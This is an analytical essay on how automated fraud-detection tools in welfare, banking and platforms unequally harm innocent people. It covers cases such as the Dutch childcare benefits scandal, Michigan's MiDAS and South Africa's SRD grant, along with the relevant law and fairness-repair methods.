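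| Average loss when that happens | €1,200 | €4,000 |
| Expected loss per innocent member | €6 | €60 |

The expected loss is ten times as high in B, but an audit of error rates would find no difference. To close this gap by changing only the model, the agency would have to cut B's false positive rate to 0.5%, and it would probably miss a lot more fraud. It would be easier to keep paying people during the check and help them reply.

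The model mostly determines the first factor, human review the second, and the rules on repayment and penalties the third. Because the factors multiply, it makes little sense to attribute a share of the harm, such as 40%, to the model, but it is reasonable to ask what would have happened if one factor had been different.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands refunds between 33.3% and 96% of a family's childcare costs, and the poorest families get the highest share. It pays in advance and works out the final amount later, so there are always some families who have to pay part of it back. From 2011, the government treated suspected fraud much more harshly. In 2013 the tax authority began using a "risk classification model", which Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes in detail.

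The developers built the model by comparing past applications that officials had judged correct and incorrect. The model gave each new application points for several dozen risk factors. The tax authority automatically approved low-scoring applications and sent the highest-scoring ones to an official, who wasn't told why the score was high. One of the factors was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and applicants without it got higher scores. The government replied to Amnesty that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. That is hard to accept, since the model scored two otherwise identical applicants differently if only one was Dutch.

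When the model selected a family, the family's payments stopped immediately. Officials asked for more evidence but often wouldn't say what was wrong or missing. They could label a parent a fraudster for any error, however small, and could reclaim everything because of a missing signature or a late payment of the parent's own contribution. The authority also had to show that its fraud detection paid for itself, which gave it a reason to reclaim as much as possible.

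The rules harmed poorer families more, even when everyone made the same mistake. Suppose two families each spent €9,000 on childcare, and the poorer one received a 96% refund while the richer one received 33.3%. If both had to repay the full refund, the poorer family would owe €8,640 and the richer one €2,997. If officials labelled both as fraudsters, the poorer family would also lose the right to pay in instalments, because the authority automatically assumed intent or gross negligence when the debt was over €3,000.

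Amnesty International describes families in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal who fell into debt, lost jobs or homes, became ill or split up. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

### How much did the model cause?

The model probably affected who was harmed more than how badly they were harmed. If the authority had removed citizenship from the inputs, fewer foreign parents might have come under suspicion, but a family would still have lost its whole benefit over a missing signature. Letting parents correct small errors would have reduced most wrongful flags to a delay and some paperwork, even with the same model.

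Officials also singled out foreign nationals without using the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality, at least 97% of whom had not been part of the alert. Amnesty International doesn't attribute every harm in the scandal to discrimination. Nobody appears to have published the model's error rates by nationality.

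The number of recognised victims doesn't measure the model's mistakes either, because the criteria for recognition concern how officials treated a parent, however they came to select that parent. According to Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a parent can qualify as a victim of biased treatment if, for example, officials stopped the benefit without an individual assessment, asked for far too many documents, or refused the benefit over a trivial irregularity.

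### Compensation in 2026

By the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had applied for compensation, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen* (2026). The 43,753 recognised as victims get at least €30,000 each. The average award is about €40,400, so the total is roughly €1.8 billion before claims for further damage. The formula includes €500 in compensation for distress for each half-year the problems lasted, or €10,000 for ten years.

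The compensation scheme has also made errors. Its first check missed about 14,740 of the recognised parents, or about a third, who were accepted only after a fuller assessment. Of the objections decided, 37% succeeded at least in part.

Some parents may also have been compensated wrongly. The newspaper NRC reported in June 2026 that at least 20,000 had been. The dispute is partly about whether the tax authority wrote to parents before it stopped their benefit. Sandra Palmen, the state secretary responsible, rejected the report. She wrote that the mailing records show only that a standard letter went out, not whether or how the parent answered. She also said that counting the parents who qualified for compensation because of missing letters would require redoing every assessment, which she refuses to do. Her objection to using the records alone is reasonable, but it leaves the number of victims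 uncertain, and there could be more than 20,000 even if NRC is right.

Many parents are also claiming for further damage, such as lost income or illness. The ministry had received over 20,000 such claims by June 2026 and expected about 26,000. It wants to finish by the end of 2027. According to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026), four in five parents choose to go through a foundation called SGH, which was completing about 300 claims a month and needed to complete at least 675. At 300 a month, the 7,250 claims it had in July would take two years. Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reports that by October the ministry was expected to miss its target, and that Palmen told parliament each year of delay would cost about €200 million.

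Parents who choose to have their losses calculated individually have to make a plausible case that the scandal caused those losses. Damages claims normally require this, but it is difficult for people who lost their homes and papers years ago, and it resembles the demands for proof that started their problems.

Some losses are hard to attribute to a wrongful flag, even with good data. The Dutch government is taking measures for young people who were taken into care after their parents became victims of the childcare benefits scandal, according to 1848.nl's *Voortgang Uithuisplaatsingen Kinderopvangtoeslagaffaire (UHP KOT)* (2026). Statistics Netherlands found in 2022 that comparable families outside the scandal faced child-protection measures about as often as the victims' families. The scandal may therefore not have increased removals overall, but it could still have contributed to some.

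### Michigan's unemployment system

Michigan's MiDAS system shows how much harm a tool can do without machine learning. From October 2013 to August 2015, it compared unemployment claims with employers' records and issued many fraud findings without human review. One method spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly over the 13 weeks of the quarter. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first six weeks, lost the job and then claimed benefits would appear to have earned $500 every week, including the weeks spent unemployed.

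MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account the person no longer used, and treated a failure to reply as evidence of fraud. Michigan law allowed a penalty of up to four times the disputed amount, so an alleged overpayment of $2,000 could become a debt of $10,000 before interest. The state collected these debts from wages and tax refunds.

When the unemployment agency later reviewed its decisions, it found that 85% of 40,195 fully automated fraud findings were wrong. Of another 22,589 findings in which staff played some part, 44% were wrong. These figures don't measure how likely an honest claimant was to be accused, and the two sets of cases may have differed in difficulty. Still, the comparison suggests that human involvement reduced errors but left far too many.

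A careful reviewer would have caught the earnings error, and a lower penalty would have made each mistake less costly. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action. The review figures don't show whether the errors affected any racial or income group more than others.

### Account bans on Meta's platforms

In mid-2025, many Facebook and Instagram users complained that Meta had wrongly accused them of breaking rules on child sexual exploitation and banned them. BBC News reported on people who lost years of photographs or access to their businesses, and Meta restored some accounts after journalists asked about them. A petition about wrongful bans gathered more than 27,000 signatures. Meta admitted that an error had affected Facebook groups but denied a wider problem with accounts. Complaints continued, and in January 2026 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions,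 took up its first case about permanently disabling an account.

Nobody appears to have measured whether these bans affected some groups more than others. A petition can't show this, because people who sign it aren't a random sample of those banned. The loss probably varied widely, since someone who sells through Instagram loses more from a ban than someone who rarely logs in. The accusation itself is unusually damaging, even if nobody outside Meta acts on it.

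The Digital Services Act gives users in the European Union some protection. A platform must give reasons for a suspension and offer a free complaints process, in which decisions can't be made by automated means alone. Users can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, although the platform doesn't have to follow its decision.

### People whom the tools miss, and people who stop claiming

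A tool with a low false positive rate can still harm a group by missing attacks on its members. When Meta had no Hebrew classifier for hostile speech, Palestinians were more exposed to incitement in Hebrew. The expected harm can be measured in the same way as for false positives, by multiplying the chance of an attack by the miss rate and the loss from a missed attack.

Other people stop using a system after it flags them. In a 2018 study of US tax audits conducted by mail, Guyton and colleagues found that people who had been audited were less likely to claim the Earned Income Tax Credit for several years afterward. Some of them probably weren't entitled to it, so the drop in claims is only partly a harm. But people who are entitled to the credit and give it up to avoid another audit lose money every year, and a review of the system's flags won't include that loss.

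South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant is a larger example. The government introduced it in 2020 for adults with almost no income, and it now pays R370 (about $23) a month. New rules in April 2022 allowed only online applications and made automated bank checks override conflicting records. In a later challenge, *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), Judge Twala noted that applications fell from over 15.8 million in March 2022 to 8.1 million in April, and approvals from 10.9 million to 5.6 million.

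These figures imply an approval rate of 69% in both months, so the number of recipients halved because fewer people applied, not because the system rejected a larger share of applicants. The online-only rule may have discouraged some people from applying, but the government had also cut the income limit from R595 to R350, and these figures don't show how much each change contributed.

### What the courts have required

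Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) explains that the South African bank checks could treat any deposit as income, including a short-term loan or money someone was holding for another person. The social development department defended the checks as "one of the most effective and accurate mechanisms" for finding out an applicant's means, according to Daily Maverick (2026). The government conceded in court that applicants who appealed could not submit new evidence, so a person with a misread deposit had no way to explain it.

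In January 2025 the High Court struck down the online-only rule and the automated bank and database checks. It ordered the government to accept applications in person and to raise the grant and the income limit over time.

The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. The department's lawyers argued that staff could never replace an online system that reaches 15 million people a month, and that changing the checks would halt payments. The campaigners' lawyers replied that up to 33% of applicants were wrongly excluded and that officials refused 99% of about a million appeals a month (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*).

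The 33% is one side's claim, and it is very high. If there are 15 million applicants and about 8 million recipients, it would mean roughly five in seven refusals are wrong. The 99% isn't evidence that the original refusals were right, because an appeal that repeats the same check on the same data will nearly always give the same answer.

*Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that one judge asked whether people too poor to buy a phone should have to apply online. The Treasury warned that expanding the grant could cost up to R139 billion a year. That concern applies to the size of the grant and the income limit, and it doesn't justify refusing people who qualify under the existing rules. The court had still not ruled by 25 November, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026).

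SyRI, an earlier Dutch system, combined up to 17 categories of data from bodies such as the tax authority, the police and local councils to find possible benefit fraud. A central office replaced names with codes, compared the records with a risk model and sent the identities of suspicious cases to a ministry. One published example of a warning sign was having several garages and having owned several vehicles. The government kept the actual model secret, even from parliament, because it thought fraudsters could use the details to avoid detection.

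In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation breached the right to privacy. The court accepted that fighting benefit fraud is a legitimate aim and that the state may use new technology to do it, but found that the law did not strike a fair balance with privacy. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) point out in *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* that the ruling was tied to the circumstances of the case and has limited relevance to fraud detection in general. The case may be of practical value because campaign groups and a trade union challenged the system as a whole, so no claimant first had to discover a secret flag and prove it wrong.

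### Rights under European law

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law. Where an organisation relies on consent or a contract, the person can still demand human review, give their side and contest the result. A law that authorises automated decisions must include suitable safeguards.

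An operator can't necessarily avoid Article 22 by having a person approve the score. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another organisation "draws strongly" on it. In 2025 the court added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how their data led to the result, and that a company can't refuse just by citing trade secrets. Article 22 is much more likely to cover a flag that stops a family's income than one that only prompts a quick check, which may fall outside it.

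The EU's AI Act regulates the systems themselves. It treats AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. AI that monitors and evaluates employees' behaviour is also high-risk, which probably includes much insider-threat scoring. So is credit scoring, but with an exception for detecting financial fraud. A model that helps an agency reclaim childcare benefit would therefore face strict rules, while a bank's model that blocks the same parent's account generally would not.

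The high-risk rules require human oversight, checks on data quality and, for public bodies, an assessment of effects on fundamental rights. People can also ask for an explanation of a decision that seriously affects them. These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but this year's amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make older systems comply, unless they significantly change the design before then. A benefit model already in use could therefore run for more than three years before it has to comply.

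### Disparate impact in the United States

American law has traditionally offered another route through its disparate-impact rules, which prohibit a form of indirect discrimination. These rules suit statistical models well because nobody has to prove that the designers meant to discriminate.

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing these rules. An executive order in April 2025 directed agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from its credit rules, and in December the Justice Department removed it from its regulations for organisations that receive federal money.

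Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and the order can't repeal a statute. Workers can therefore still sue over a hiring or monitoring tool, and some state laws also allow such claims. Benefit claimants are in a weaker position. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that individuals can't sue to enforce the disparate-impact regulations on federally funded programmes, so claimants depended on agencies that have now stepped back from enforcing them. Claimants can still argue that the state took their money without a fair process, as the people accused by MiDAS did. They don't need evidence about groups to make that argument, but it doesn't help someone who got a fair hearing and was flagged more often than their neighbours.

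## Which repairs reduce the disparity, and at what cost?

Fairness constraints in training and separate thresholds for each group can both narrow a gap in false positive rates, but the system then usually misses more fraud or flags more innocent people in another group. Responding less severely to flags can reduce the harm without changing the model. Human review is less dependable, because reviewers can adopt the model's biases and have their own.

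### Constraints during training

Cruz, Belém and colleagues (2022), in *FairGBM*, added a fairness constraint to gradient boosting, a popular method for fraud models. Gradient boosting builds a model from many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Ordinary training minimises prediction error. With two groups, FairGBM in effect minimises

prediction error + λ × (higher false positive rate − lower false positive rate).

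λ is the price of unfairness, and it starts at zero. In each round, the program adds a tree that reduces the total, then measures the gap between the groups and raises λ if the gap is too large. Eventually, narrowing the gap reduces the total more than fitting the data slightly better would.

A false positive rate changes only when someone's score crosses the threshold, so a small improvement in an innocent person's score usually leaves the rate unchanged and gives the training process no direction to follow. When FairGBM adds a tree, it therefore replaces each innocent person's contribution to the rate with log(1 + eˢ), where s is the person's score in log-odds. This function rises smoothly from 0.13 at s = −2 to 2.13 at s = 2. FairGBM still uses the real false positive rates to update λ.

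The team at Feedzai tested the method on real bank account applications, comparing age groups with the same 5% limit on wrongful flags as Pombal and colleagues. The team trained many versions and picked those with the best combined score, weighted three quarters for detection and one quarter for fairness.

| Method | Fraud caught | Fairness score (100% = equal false positive rates) |
|---|---|---|
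| FairGBM | 65.9% | 87.5% |
| Ordinary gradient boosting | 61.1% | 66.6% |
| Reweighting with random search | 37.4% | 84.6% |
| Grid search over constraints | 23.7% | 98.4% |

FairGBM caught more fraud than the ordinary method partly because the selection rule traded some of the ordinary models' detection for fairness. When the rule gave detection 95% of the weight, FairGBM was still fairer, and the difference in fraud caught was small enough to be due to chance. The constraint therefore reduced fraud detection little on this dataset, though training took 2.4 times as long.

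The fairer models did leave some applicants worse off. The ordinary models caught the most fraud at a fairness score of about 33%. If the score is the lower false positive rate divided by the higher one, and a fifth of 100,000 honest applicants are older, an overall false positive rate of 5% at that score means wrongly flagging about 10.7% of older applicants and 3.6% of younger ones. At a score of 87.5% and the same overall rate, the figures are 5.6% and 4.9%, so about 1,000 fewer older applicants and about 1,000 more younger ones are wrongly flagged.

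### Do the gains last?

Feedzai researchers also published artificial data for testing such methods. *Turning the Tables* (Jesus, Pombal and colleagues, 2022) introduces the six Bank Account Fraud datasets, each with a million applications over eight months. The researchers generated them with a neural network trained on real applications, after adding noise to protect privacy. In the basic version, the best ordinary models wrongly flagged people over 50 more than three times as often as younger people. Fraud was twice as common among the older group, which would explain a twofold gap if precision and catch rates were equal, but not a threefold one.

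The other five versions of the data contain deliberate biases. In one, two extra inputs help identify fraud better in one group for the first six months, then stop helping, as can happen when fraudsters learn to avoid a warning sign. Models trained on the early months caught much less fraud later and were no fairer. The best models on the basic data were often not the best on the other versions. Jesus and colleagues tested only ordinary models, so their results show how hard the problem is but not how well a fairness constraint would address it.

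*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that error rates that are equal across groups stay equal when the groups' base rates change, while some other fairness criteria can stop being met. The proof assumes that the characteristics of wrongdoers and of innocent people within each group stay the same. Fraudsters who change their methods violate this assumption, so miss rates may become unequal. False positive rates are more likely to stay equal because honest people have less reason to change their behavior. However, Amsterdam's reweighted model shows that even a correction aimed at wrongful flags can fail on live cases.

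Disparities are also harder to repair when a small group has few fraud cases. *Fair for a few* (2025) tests fairness methods on fraud data with extremely few fraud cases among older people. Such data can be balanced by keeping equal numbers of honest and fraudulent cases from both age groups. If 4% of 500,000 applicants are older and 1% of every group commits fraud, there are 200 older fraudsters, so the balanced data would contain only 800 records. *OT-FairBoost* (2026), a newer constrained form of gradient boosting, reports a strong balance of accuracy and fairness, but on census and crime data rather than fraud data.

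Narrowing the gap on one measure can also widen it on another. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) finds that, in tests on four standard datasets, existing repairs moved unfairness from one measure to another, while better accuracy reduced the total. This favours improving the data or the model's target where possible. In the US tax study, changing the target reversed the racial gap without any fairness constraint.

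### Separate thresholds

An operator can require a higher score before flagging members of one group, without changing the model. Suppose the group has 20,000 people, 2% of whom are committing fraud, and the higher threshold lowers the false positive rate from 6% to 4% and the share of fraudsters caught from 80% to 72%. The tool would then wrongly flag 392 fewer people and miss 32 more fraudsters.

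| | Original threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent people flagged | 1,176 | 784 |
| Fraudsters caught | 320 | 288 |
| Fraudsters missed | 80 | 112 |
| Precision | 21.4% | 26.9% |

The change spares 392 innocent people and misses 32 more frauds, about one for every 12 people spared. If each fraud costs £700, the agency loses £22,400, or £57 per person spared. That seems cheap if a wrongful flag costs someone a month's rent, but less so if it causes a brief delay. If the other group's rates were already 4% and 80%, the change would also replace a gap in false positive rates with an eight-point gap in miss rates. Where fraudsters steal older people's identities, a more lenient threshold for older applicants also exposes more older people to identity theft.

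Separate thresholds are simple but hard to beat. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, trained 11,000 models on census and medical survey data. They suspected that earlier comparisons had favoured complicated methods by starting from different models or allowing different amounts of unfairness. So they removed each model's fairness constraint by choosing its most accurate thresholds, then compared methods at the same level of fairness. Setting thresholds by group on the most accurate model matched or beat every other method, including FairGBM, which Cruz had helped to develop. None of the data concerned fraud, which is much rarer than the outcomes these models predicted.

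*Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) proves that, for a single fairness measure and accurate estimates of risk, every best possible trade-off between fairness and the operator's benefit uses a separate threshold for each group. If a rule doesn't use thresholds, swapping some decisions within a group can always raise the operator's benefit without changing the fairness score. For some measures, including equal precision, the best rule may select the people in one group with the *lowest* estimated probability. In fraud detection, that would mean flagging the least suspicious people in the group to make the precision figures match, which is a good reason not to optimise a fairness measure blindly.

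Group-specific thresholds may do little to reduce the disparity if they were not set for the small share of people an agency checks. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) applied group thresholds to a tax model and then selected the top 0.644% of returns. The paper suggests that the adjustment mostly affected borderline cases, not the highest-scoring returns that would be audited. An agency could avoid this by setting the thresholds near the top of the ranking. It would still need to know each person's group when making the decision, whereas FairGBM needs that information only in training.

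### When separate thresholds may be illegal

If each group has its own threshold, two people with the same score can get different treatment because of their sex or ethnicity. EU law calls less favourable treatment on such grounds direct discrimination. It permits "positive action" to help disadvantaged groups, but *The Neutrality Fallacy* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2024) explains that the Court of Justice has interpreted this narrowly in employment cases. The court rejected an automatic preference for equally qualified women in *Kalanke*, but accepted a similar preference in *Marschall* because an individual man's circumstances could override it. By analogy, a group threshold might be lawful only as a tie-breaker between people with nearly equal scores, and only if someone considers each case individually.

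Weerts and colleagues argue that many fairness repairs prevent discrimination and so aren't positive action. In their view, a repair doesn't grant a group a preference if it corrects for biased labels that inflate the group's scores, or for a model that is less accurate for that group. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights likewise found that Breeze, a dating app that wanted to recommend dark-skinned and non-Dutch users as often as others, would not be giving them preferential treatment. It also found that Breeze had to take measures. For fraud tools, this argument is strongest where there is evidence of a fault, and weaker where the gap follows from real differences in base rates.

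The method of closing a gap may also matter legally. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) describes a case in which the Court of Justice required a benefit to be extended to everyone rather than withdrawn from the favoured workers. A court might therefore disapprove of a bank that equalises false positive rates by flagging more innocent people in the better-treated group, though that is an inference from employment law.

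*Towards a Flexible Framework for Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) states that employers in the United States may not adjust test results by race. It considers repairs made before or during training easier to justify under EU law than later adjustments. That distinction may be unsound, because Wilms and Heitz found that a model trained to reduce a gap between groups, without access to the protected attribute, had in effect learned a different threshold for each group. If explicitly setting different thresholds for each group is discriminatory, it is unclear why a model that reproduces them through proxies should be lawful.

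### Gentler responses to a flag

An operator can match its response to the strength of the evidence. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) describes a card-fraud system that approves low-risk payments, declines very high-risk ones and sends most of those in between to human analysts. A bank could also ask the customer to confirm a doubtful payment instead of blocking it.

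If a bank gives 1,000 honest customers an extra check instead of blocking their payments, and the check wrongly rejects 10%, then 100 customers lose the payment instead of all 1,000. But the extra check can have its own disparity, as one identity product did in the US government's test. A bank needs to measure errors at the end of the whole process, because an unfair check produces unfair refusals even when the model before it is fair.

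A time limit on account freezes mainly helps the people who have the most trouble proving their innocence. In an invented example, a bank freezes the accounts of 500 innocent people in each of two groups.

| Time needed to clear the account | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 400 people | 200 people |
| 10 days | 80 people | 220 people |
| 60 days | 20 people | 80 people |
| Average freeze, no limit | 6.4 days | 15.2 days |
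| Average freeze, 10-day limit | 4.4 days | 7.2 days |

The limit cuts the gap from 8.8 days to 2.8 but doesn't change either false positive rate. It also lets some fraudsters get their money after ten days, so a bank might allow extensions when it has specific evidence beyond the score.

Benefit agencies can keep paying people while reviewing their cases. Suppose an agency flags 1,000 people who each receive £100 a week, 75% of them are innocent, and a review takes four weeks. Continuing to pay gets £300,000 to innocent people on time and puts £100,000 at risk, some of which the agency may recover. This works less well for a one-off advance, because the payment itself is under review, but an agency could pay part of it immediately.

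Delays in Britain were typically short, while payments were stopped in Sweden and the Netherlands. This difference supports these measures, though it is not a controlled comparison.

### Do reviewers correct a model's bias?

Human oversight can reduce the disparity, but not reliably. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for jobs or loans. Some decided alone, while others saw ratings from a model that used gender and nationality or from one that used neither. The professionals earned more if the applicants they chose performed well.

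Without a model, the professionals favoured women and Germans. The fair model removed their preference for women but not the one for Germans. The model that used gender and nationality favoured men and Germans, and it pushed the professionals' choices against women and Italians, even though the researchers had warned that relying on it could lead to discrimination. The professionals followed the two models equally often, but neither closely. Even when the ratings differed widely, they chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55% of the time.

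Other studies find stronger automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion if doing so took extra effort. This matters for fraud teams, where clearing someone may require a written justification while confirming a flag may take one click.

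Experiments may exaggerate automation bias, however. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that didn't. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks close to their real jobs. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* reports that British child-welfare experts corrected wrong advice from an algorithm, but that reviewers failed to prevent discrimination in policing, medicine and sentencing.

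Explanations have had mixed results. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine found that people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, however, found that explanations aimed at fairness made parole decisions fairer.

Even unbiased reviewers don't remove a relative disparity. If a model wrongly flags 100 people in group A and 200 in an equally large group B, and reviewers clear 80% of each, 20 people in A and 40 in B remain wrongly flagged. The harm falls by four fifths in both groups, but B still has twice as much as A. If reviewers instead clear 90% in A and 70% in B, 10 and 60 people remain, and the disparity grows from twofold to sixfold.

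Hiding the score from reviewers is an easy precaution. A bank investigator interviewed for *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (2022) said that knowing the score "absolutely influences the way I would treat an alert". The study suggests evaluating whether to hide the score or replace it with a more informative explanation. But reviewers who know that every case comes from a model can still infer that a case is suspicious, so DWP's control group is useful.

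An operator can test how seeing an AI's verdicts affects its own staff's decisions. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025), 167 security analysts sorted suspicious emails. One group saw the AI's verdicts, another got the emails in the same AI-chosen order without the verdicts, and a third got them in random order. Comparing the first two groups isolates the effect of seeing a verdict. A benefit agency could use this design and compare wrongful refusals by nationality or age. Ugale (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, argues that pilots and audits of anti-fraud tools should examine how examiners use the scores as well as whether the model is accurate.

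### What appeals reveal

A successful appeal corrects one mistake and can reveal the cause of many others, such as a bank check that counts loans as income. But a count of successful appeals can mislead an auditor because it leaves out people who didn't know they could appeal or found the process too daunting.

Suppose an agency refuses 1,000 claims in each of two groups, and 100 refusals in group A and 200 in group B are wrong. In A, 60% of the wrongly refused people appeal, compared with 20% in B. If all these appeals succeed and nobody else appeals, the agency overturns 60 refusals in A and 40 in B. Someone reading its records of overturned refusals might conclude that it treats A worse, although it made twice as many mistakes in B.

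The agency could correct this by reopening a random sample of 200 unappealed refusals from each group. It should find about nine mistakes in A and 33 in B, enough to show that the appeal figures ranked the groups in the wrong order. But the reviewers would need new evidence, which South Africa's grant appeals didn't allow.

The share of appeals that succeed is also a poor measure of error. It rises if only people with strong cases appeal, and falls if guilty people appeal hoping to be cleared by mistake.

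### When not to use a model

If the savings are small and no repair works on live cases, an operator can accept more fraud instead of using the model. McKenzie (2022), in *The optimal amount of fraud is non-zero*, argues that businesses already choose to tolerate some fraud. A shop could eliminate payment fraud by trusting nobody, but it would sell very little. Card fraud of the kind McKenzie describes costs $10 billion to $20 billion a year worldwide, and businesses mostly absorb it as an expense, like rent or advertising.

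A shop that turns away honest customers loses their business, so it has a reason to count its mistakes, but a benefit agency loses nothing when it wrongly refuses a claimant, who can't go elsewhere. The agency is therefore likely to put too little weight on false positives unless someone makes it count them. On the earlier rough estimates, DWP's advances model saved at most £200, before running costs, for each flagged request that staff approved. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many honest people faced a long wait or a wrongful refusal.

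The main objection to removing a model is that people would still have to choose whom to check, and their choices can be unequal too, as they were with Amsterdam's caseworkers and the Dutch student-grant inspectors. Removing a model could therefore make matters worse if the operator goes back to relying on staff's suspicions.

Random selection avoids that bias but finds much less fraud. In the group of 20,000 people, the original threshold led to 1,496 checks and caught 320 fraudsters. The same number of random checks would catch about 30 and would burden 1,466 innocent people instead of 1,176. Amsterdam lost much less than this when it shelved its model, which had barely helped investigators find problems.
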